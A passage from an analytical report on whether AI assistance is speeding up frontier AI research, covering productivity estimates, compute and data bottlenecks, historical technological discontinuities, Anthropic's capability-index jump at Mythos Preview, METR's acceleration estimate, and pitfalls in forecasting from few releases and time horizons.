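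The amount of code people produce gives another estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but called this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, assumed that researchers had previously spent half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest model, an eightfold increase in code then implies a productivity gain of the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold.

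This estimate of the overall gain stays close to threefold whether coding and other research are strong complements or close substitutes. If they are strong complements, researchers would have spent the time they saved on other work, so AI must have made coding more than 20 times as fast for output to rise eightfold. If they are close substitutes, researchers would have spent nearly all their time coding, and AI need only have made it about four times as fast.

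The quality of the code matters more. AI systems may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may ask for tools they don't really need. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as it should be, and AI helps less with the most important code, the gain falls to about twofold, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5-fold.

Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's 2.8-fold figure into algorithmic research that is 1.77 times as fast and overall progress that is about 1.5 times as fast. With the lower exponent implied by Anthropic, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast. Neither conversion includes growth in compute. Kwa noted that Anthropic's compute is roughly tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast on its own. A developer with automated researchers will probably also have more chips, so the shortage of experiments will be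 less severe than in models that hold hardware fixed.

### Cheaper experiments

One of Davidson's replies to the compute objection is that research depends on the number of experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. The number of experiments, which the objection treats as fixed, would then grow along with the AI systems' abilities.

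More efficient training helps only if small experiments are informative enough. Skeptics reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and that more efficient training doesn't allow more of those if the largest runs still use as much hardware as before. Davidson's earlier doubts about the need for very large runs apply here too. He and Eth point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. Forethought adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world has been able to run fewer of these large experiments over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has continued.

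The historical evidence is suggestive, but the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same years, which may have made up for having fewer large experiments. The prediction of GPT-4's performance is also better evidence about scaling up a known method than about choosing between new ones. A method's advantage can depend on scale, as the comparison of Transformers with older designs showed.

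AI researchers could also waste less compute by checking each experiment for mistakes before running it, stopping it once the result is clear, and comparing it with everything earlier experiments found. They could concentrate on work that needs little training, such as better tools or short fine-tuning runs. Davidson argued that manufacturing offers few such savings, and that data from factories that hired more workers are weak evidence about the effect of hiring much smarter ones. He put ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute makes little difference until research labor has grown by several factors of ten.

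Even so, he gave only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is a strict definition of a software intelligence explosion, and a smaller acceleration could still matter a great deal.

### When human data runs out

Better algorithms would also need suitable training data. Much of what developers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data, which they have often got from people, by filtering human writing or paying experts to demonstrate their work. AI systems that had overtaken the best human researchers could no longer improve this way. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), again by Davidson, argues that this would make progress slower, but that it would still accelerate.

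One difficulty is that better data would have to come from the AI systems themselves. They might work longer on a problem to produce a better solution than any in their training data, or design harder reinforcement learning tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers already use such methods, but these methods take more compute than selecting good existing examples.

Much less would also be written about new techniques than about old ones. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, its successors would have only a few descriptions to learn from, and current models need many more examples than people do. The developer would have to generate varied examples for each important invention, or find ways for models to learn from less data.

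Davidson argues that these problems would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. In the earlier example, the doublings took 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If poor data makes each one 50% longer, they take 3, 2.25 and about 1.7 months. The whole process lasts 12 months instead of 8, but every doubling is still faster than the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

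The argument works only if the handicap stays about the same. If producing better data became a third harder with each doubling, on top of the difficulty already in the example, every doubling would take two months and progress would no longer accelerate. Davidson gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, including that AI systems would get better at producing data as they improved, but there is no evidence yet from models beyond human level. He is less confident about the earlier stage, when developers are still trying to automate AI research. They might first need recordings or training tasks for many parts of the job, which could cause a long delay.

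Davidson thought a lack of growth in training compute could be a more serious obstacle than data. If many algorithmic gains depend on larger runs, progress might be only half as fast when runs stay the same size. That would halve r and could prevent acceleration altogether. However, halving Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 to 0.6 would count much of the same effect twice, because they had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 to account for researchers being unable to move on to larger hardware.

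## Whether capabilities have arrived in jumps

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. A jump like that could come from a larger training run, a batch of saved improvements, a single discovery, or AI systems that had begun to speed up research. Only later models can show whether it was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. By Anthropic's published scores, its models have since stayed above the old trend without moving much further from it. METR nevertheless estimates that the company's pace has roughly doubled.

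### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict. The group measures its size in years of progress at the old rate:

size = (new value − last value)/(old rate per year) − years since the last value

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 units delivers 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of 100 years or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if it subjectively judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to place the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

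The same rise is less of a jump when the earlier trend is faster. If records had been rising by 50 units a year, going from 600 to 800 in five years would have been slightly slower than expected. Progress can therefore be very fast without any discontinuity, as long as each new record is about what you would expect from the previous ones.

The result also depends on the shape of the assumed trend. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was around 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

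### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, which came from 63 events. For 48 of those events, the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure from it to mean much. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
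| SS Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
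| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

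Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined why these ten events stood out. Several involved a threshold. Early airplanes were already about as fast as ocean liners, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Their speed kept improving while their range grew, so the first plane to cross without stopping was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross at all, far above any plane of the time. Someone who had followed rockets separately from planes could have predicted both the speed and the timing of the jump.

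In other cases, somebody decided to build something extreme. The Great Eastern was built largely because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The German army may have wanted the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and accepted poor accuracy and a small payload in return for range. Grace suggests such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

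Narrow measures jumped more often than broad ones. Features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all the other measures. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a discontinuity of ten years or more. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier results in image recognition, and the best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of its trend. Four years would be a very large lead in AI today, so the ten-year threshold is too high to be very useful for recent models.

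Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a new rate of progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. After YBa₂Cu₃O₇, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

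### The debate over continuous progress

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have long disagreed about whether very powerful AI will arrive through continuous progress. Christiano thinks it will, because before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the economy, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable, and companies will be spending heavily to improve it. In 2018 he turned this view into a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The world economy normally takes decades to double, so he was predicting very rapid change, but with visible steps along the way.

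Yudkowsky expects much less warning. He thinks people can't use a smooth curve for a measure such as loss to predict when a system will gain an important ability. He cites human evolution as an example. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, yet only humans developed science and industry. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny change can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

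AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leans toward Christiano's view. It says a large discontinuity in any particular technology is quite unlikely by default, and it calls the arguments that AGI (AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks) would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

History offers only limited support for this conclusion. Past trends in shipping or explosives would look the same whether or not AI has a dangerous threshold. People can also choose the trend that suits them. When a new method makes progress much faster, someone who believes in continuity can point to a longer or broader trend on which the change looks ordinary, and someone who expects jumps can point to a narrower one. Measurements of AI itself avoid some of these problems, and the clearest case so far is Mythos Preview.

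### How Anthropic measured the jump

Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the AECI, in the system card for Mythos Preview. It applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few of the benchmarks and models appear in both sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores, although both scales are set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

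To look for a change of pace, Anthropic plots the AECI scores of its own models against time. It includes only models that beat all its earlier ones, and uses each model's best score across different settings. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores rise twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

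Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the slope after the breakpoint was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

The ratio varies this much because the later line covers so little time. Suppose scores rise by b points a year and one model then lands J points above the trend. A line to that model from a breakpoint τ years earlier has a slope of b + J/τ, so the ratio is

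1 + J/(b × τ)

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its fit to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 had a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. A single jump of that size, with no change in the underlying pace, would make the slope over the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview about 2.2 times the earlier slope. Over the 61 days from Opus 4.6, it would be about 3.6 times. These ratios are similar to the ones Anthropic reported, so a single jump would produce numbers like Anthropic's. The higher ratios are mostly due to starting the measurement close to the jump.

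At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points puts Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the trend. With the slightly steeper earlier slopes from the two-line fits, the lead would be about four and a half months. This is tiny by AI Impacts' standard, but Anthropic's trend started only in March 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, so the jump equals about a fifth of the time the trend had covered.

Mythos Preview's index score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. In the statistical model behind the index, a one-point rise in capability changes the expected benchmark score by about α × p × (1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the AI model's current score as a fraction. This change is 0.25α at a score of 50% and 0.0475α, about a fifth as much, at 95%. Large and small differences in ability therefore produce almost the same benchmark score once an AI model gets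 nearly everything right.

To test how stable the result was, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models and repeated the calculation. It also recalculated the index at each earlier release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at first. The slope still bent upward at Mythos Preview, but the size of the bend varied widely. Anthropic considered its choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty.

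### Possible causes

Anthropic attributed the bend to specific advances by its human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available then. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

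Anthropic had other reasons for doubting that AI had doubled its own pace of progress. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff reported several cases in which the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into these cases and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company also judged that the productivity gains its staff reported were too small to double overall progress.

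Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet helped to build a successor. That is a good reason not to credit the acceleration to Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how much Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had contributed. The interviews are better evidence of that, though people may find it easier to say who had the main idea than to judge how much AI tools sped up the coding and testing around it.

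A larger model is another plausible cause. Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier above the Opus series, and moving to a bigger kind of model could give a developer a one-time gain. By the 2025 estimates of Ho and colleagues, five months of frontier progress equals about 0.23 units on their scale and takes about four times as much effective compute. A new tier could well bring a fourfold increase beyond ordinary growth. Some outsiders have guessed that Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be close to the trend for the industry's largest runs but could still be far above Anthropic's own.

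Opus 4.7 fits this explanation well. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview but was only about one point above the old line, within the error bars. If Anthropic had been improving everything faster, Opus 4.7 should have been well above the trend too. The cause of the jump seems to have been specific to Mythos Preview's training. It could have been the model's size, or a research advance that needed a new pre-training run and so didn't reach Opus 4.7.

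These two causes could easily have worked together. Some improvements help more at larger scales, and researchers may need to solve technical problems before they can train a much larger model well. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the jump between research and compute.

The choice of benchmarks probably also affected the size of the jump. Mythos Preview was unusually strong at cybersecurity. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. An index with more tests of this kind would show a bigger jump.

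A test of research engineering gives a different picture. In this test, a model tries to make the training of a small language model run faster. Anthropic repeated it in June 2026 after finding that earlier results had depended on which processor a run happened to get:

| Model | Release | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 31× |
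| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 61× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 51× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 2026 | 33× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 70× |

The speedup had nearly doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so another doubling by Mythos Preview was not much of a break from the trend. Opus 4.7 also came close to Mythos Preview on this test, although it was well behind on the AECI. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, mainly because it usually stopped after one round of further optimization. Behavior like that can strongly affect the result of a single test, which is a good reason to use an index.

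Benchmark selection probably doesn't fully explain the jump, because Anthropic's later Mythos models also scored above the old line after the company changed the set of benchmarks. Most likely, a larger model and new research both contributed, and the mix of tests made the jump look somewhat bigger or smaller than it was.

### Anthropic's models after April

If AI systems had started a cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, scores should have moved further and further above the old trend. Anthropic made this argument in June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The new model scored about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had, so Anthropic concluded that the earlier trend was continuing at a higher level.

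Each system card recalculates the whole index, so scores from different cards can't show small changes. The table gives the scores from three of them:

| System card | Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 156.19 to 162.84 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
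| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Mythos 5's score fell by almost two points between June and September because Anthropic had updated the data. Comparing its June score with the September score for Mythos 5.1 would therefore suggest almost no progress in twelve weeks.

Comparisons within a card are safer. In the June card, Mythos 5 is 2.38 points above Mythos Preview, which came out 63 days earlier. That is 13.8 points a year, almost exactly the old slope. In the September card, Mythos 5.1 is 2.52 points above Mythos 5, which came out 84 days earlier, or 11 points a year. The two gains total 4.9 points between April 7 and September 1. If scores had kept rising at 28.8 points a year, the lower of the two steep slopes from April, the gain would have been 11.6 points. At 67.4 points a year, it would have been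 27.

The intervals are wide, so the true gain could be much higher or lower than 4.9 points. But a slope near 67 would have been obvious by September, and even a doubling should have begun to show.

Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, with a score statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. The gains seen in Mythos Preview had therefore reached a second series of models. Size alone can't explain this unless Opus 5 was also larger than earlier Opus models, although Anthropic could have used a Mythos model to help train it. Anthropic didn't think the result showed a further change of slope, but said the evidence was not conclusive.

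By September Anthropic was more definite, describing the jump in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as "a one-time event" that had moved the whole trend line upward without making later progress permanently faster. But it thought that using recent models internally had been a key factor in keeping up its current rate of progress. It also warned that its measures lag and could miss a very recent acceleration.

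Results on other tests mostly match the index. In CoBench, an internal evaluation, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Mythos 5 did somewhat worse on it than Mythos Preview. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. With Mythos 5.1, METR saw signs of an above-trend gain in some skills useful for AI research. The model was much better than Opus 5 at a contest to train a small language model quickly, but still below expert level on tests that need more judgment.

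Another release followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the model moderately more capable than its predecessor. One more model can't settle the question of pace. A release 69 days after Mythos 5.1 should gain about 2.6 points at the old slope and about 5.1 at twice that slope, and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in any one score.

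### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

METR reached a different conclusion after studying Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

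METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Based on all its evidence, METR put the overall acceleration at around 2 on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

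This is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's "one-time event" than it first appears, because METR's period includes the jump. Ordinary growth would raise scores by 13.6 points in a year, and a jump of 5.8 points would bring the total to 19.4, or 1.4 times as much. A straight line fitted to models spread evenly over the year would be steeper still, at about 1.6 times the old slope, because the jump came in the middle. A single jump could therefore account for roughly half to two thirds of the acceleration METR measured, even if the pace was the same before and after it.

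The two comparisons also use different baselines. METR compared the recent period with March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's baseline runs up to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so it includes the models from the winter. If progress sped up in late 2025, Anthropic's baseline includes some of the faster progress that METR counts as acceleration.

METR tried other ways of analyzing the scores and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

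*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR reviewed performance data for both released and unreleased models, though it didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones. Anthropic has said it has at least two models it doesn't plan to release. If Anthropic's progress sped up over the summer, those models might show it before any public score does.

METR and Anthropic disagree less about causes than their headlines suggest. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview. But METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI assistance, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. This makes it less likely that a larger model was the main reason for the whole year's gains,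 although Mythos Preview's size could still have mattered in April.

The disagreement affects judgments about whether Anthropic's models have reached the company's warning level for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had by mid-July. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that level, and Mowshowitz objected to the decision.

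The bend of April 2026 therefore brought a lasting increase in the level of capability, but the scores Anthropic has published do not show a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. METR's estimate is a serious reason to think the underlying pace has also risen, but the evidence it has made public is compatible with anything from a small increase to a doubling.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

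OpenAI's largest training run produced no comparable jump on the public index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on September 3. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores rose at about 14 points a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have gained another 2.4 to 3.8 points by GPT-6 Astra's release, depending on when in June GPT-5.6 Sol came out. It gained four, which puts GPT-6 Astra at most about six weeks ahead of that trend.

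This makes Mythos Preview look less like part of a sudden acceleration across the industry. It also shows how much the choice of measure matters, since GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was enormous. A narrow measure of AI can jump while a broad one hardly moves, as in AI Impacts' older examples from other fields.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. This resembles the larger-model explanation for Mythos Preview, but it comes from a developer that had less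 reason to play down its rival's research.

Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave AI more credit in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark may refer partly to work done after the October report, and faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress.

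Both statements could be true for the same period. If new improvements become harder to find, a developer may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. Anthropic described its own position in September in much the same way. The trend line can therefore stay straight even when AI is contributing a lot, and measuring that contribution would require estimating how fast the developer would have progressed without it.

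## Forecasting from a small number of large releases

Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate a trend from the models that developers have released. When a developer saves its improvements for a few large runs, there are few data points to extrapolate from. OpenAI, for example, released only three models known to use new base models between February 2025 and September 2026. With so little data, an early release date or one unusually high score can move a forecast by years.

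### The same progress at two release intervals

Suppose a developer's research improves its best internal model by exactly one point a month on a capability index. Outsiders see only the best released model:

| Month | Best internal model | Best released model, quarterly releases | Best released model, yearly releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
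| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Quarterly releases follow the research closely, but with yearly releases the public score stays flat for a year and then rises 12 points in a day. A forecaster can correct for this by dividing the gain by the time since the last release. The rate is still 12 points a year, and AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero.

The correction stops working if the developer also releases small updates between large runs. Suppose the developer releases a post-training update in month 9 that delivers only 2 of the 9 points its research has gained by then. Outsiders see a gain of 2 points in nine months and then 10 points in the next three. The same formula gives a discontinuity of three and a half years, although the research progressed at a constant pace.

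Having few releases also gives the latest one more influence over the trend. If there are n evenly spaced releases, T years apart, and the last score is J points too high, the slope of an ordinary least-squares line rises by

6J/(n(n + 1)T)

Suppose the true slope is 12 points a year and the latest model scores 6 points above that trend. Over two years, a line fitted to nine quarterly releases has a slope of 13.6 points a year, and a line fitted to three yearly releases has a slope of 15. An analyst who uses only the last three quarterly releases gets 24, twice the true rate. Anthropic's steepest AECI slope ratio came from a line covering 61 days, so it was also vulnerable to distortion by a single unusual score.

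Release dates add another source of error because they lag internal progress by varying amounts. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the estimated slope since Opus 4.6 would have been a third lower. Anthropic may also have announced the model earlier in its development than usual, since it didn't plan a general release and had less reason to finish the safeguards first.

### A forecast of multi-year tasks

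One analyst used the jump at Mythos Preview to work out how long a task AI systems might be able to do by the end of 2026. The calculation uses METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability as a length of task. METR gives the model a large set of software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and fits a curve of the form

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model should succeed half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures how difficult a task the model can do, and not how long it can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

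Horizons had been doubling about every three months since 2024. Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview ran from 1.86 to about 4.3, and the analyst took a middle value of 3, which shortens the doubling time from three months to one. To get a starting point, the analyst applied the highest ratio to the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That gave 2.86 doublings, raising the horizon from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Mythos Preview. Seven more doublings would bring it to about 11,100 hours, or 5.3 years of full-time work, by the end of the year, and it would reach 300 years by the middle of 2027.

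The analyst thought this was unlikely and that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. The result is also sensitive to its inputs. The analyst had separately judged the model's gain to be worth about six months of ordinary progress, which is two doublings and gives a starting point of 48 hours instead of 87. The projection also used seven months, but almost nine were left in the year after the announcement, and counting them all would have raised the final figure from 5.3 years to about 19.

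METR published its next major measurement on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It estimated that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person up to about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. On the one-month path, the best model should have reached about 65 work weeks by September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

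The ordinary trend was much more accurate. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives 45 hours by September 3, a little over a work week. Some of this agreement is luck, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours and METR has since changed its tasks. But no plausible error in the starting point could make the one-month forecast accurate.

Forecasts have also been too conservative. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours at the median and about 40 hours at the 80th percentile. The best measured model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The Opus 4.6 result came out within weeks, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is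 close to her 80th percentile.

Cotra had relied mainly on the trend since 2019, in which horizons doubled every seven months. Starting from five hours in November 2025, that rate gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 63. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

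### What METR can measure

Nobody could have checked the 87-hour estimate for Mythos Preview in the spring. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few hard tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and people had completed and timed only five of those. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, a few results determine the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%.

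The rate of growth depends on the starting date. In the same analysis, horizons doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The rate also depends on the tasks. The new set made recent growth look faster because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one version of GPT-4's by 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

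A reanalysis from late November suggests that METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. METR had treated the human time for each task as exact, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in it. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

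A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's figures, the best models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so steady progress could have looked like an acceleration in those years.

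This is an example of the more general problem described in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no scale exists on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Steady progress is a straight line on the ECI but exponential when measured in hours of human work. Every release looks like a large jump in hours because each doubling adds more hours than all the earlier ones together.

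METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week figure therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and those tasks are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning.

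Records from inside AI companies suggest that the time horizon is much shorter in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI with horizons extrapolated from capability index scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A large gap is not surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and real work is messier, as METR has long said. A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. That slower growth is a better reason than the size of the gap to doubt long-range forecasts of what AI will do at work.

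### Models that assume smooth progress

Forecasting models often leave out individual training runs, which avoids the problem of uneven releases. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes a model in which capability rises continuously with training compute and better algorithms. "Takeoff" here is the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps 100-fold. Takeoff would last 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold.

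Smooth progress in this model can still be very fast. Davidson gave a 15% chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if progress was continuous, compared with 25% overall. Even when progress is smooth, the number of intermediate systems people see depends on how often developers release them. If effective compute grows 100-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would include only two releases at one a year, compared with 24 at one a month.

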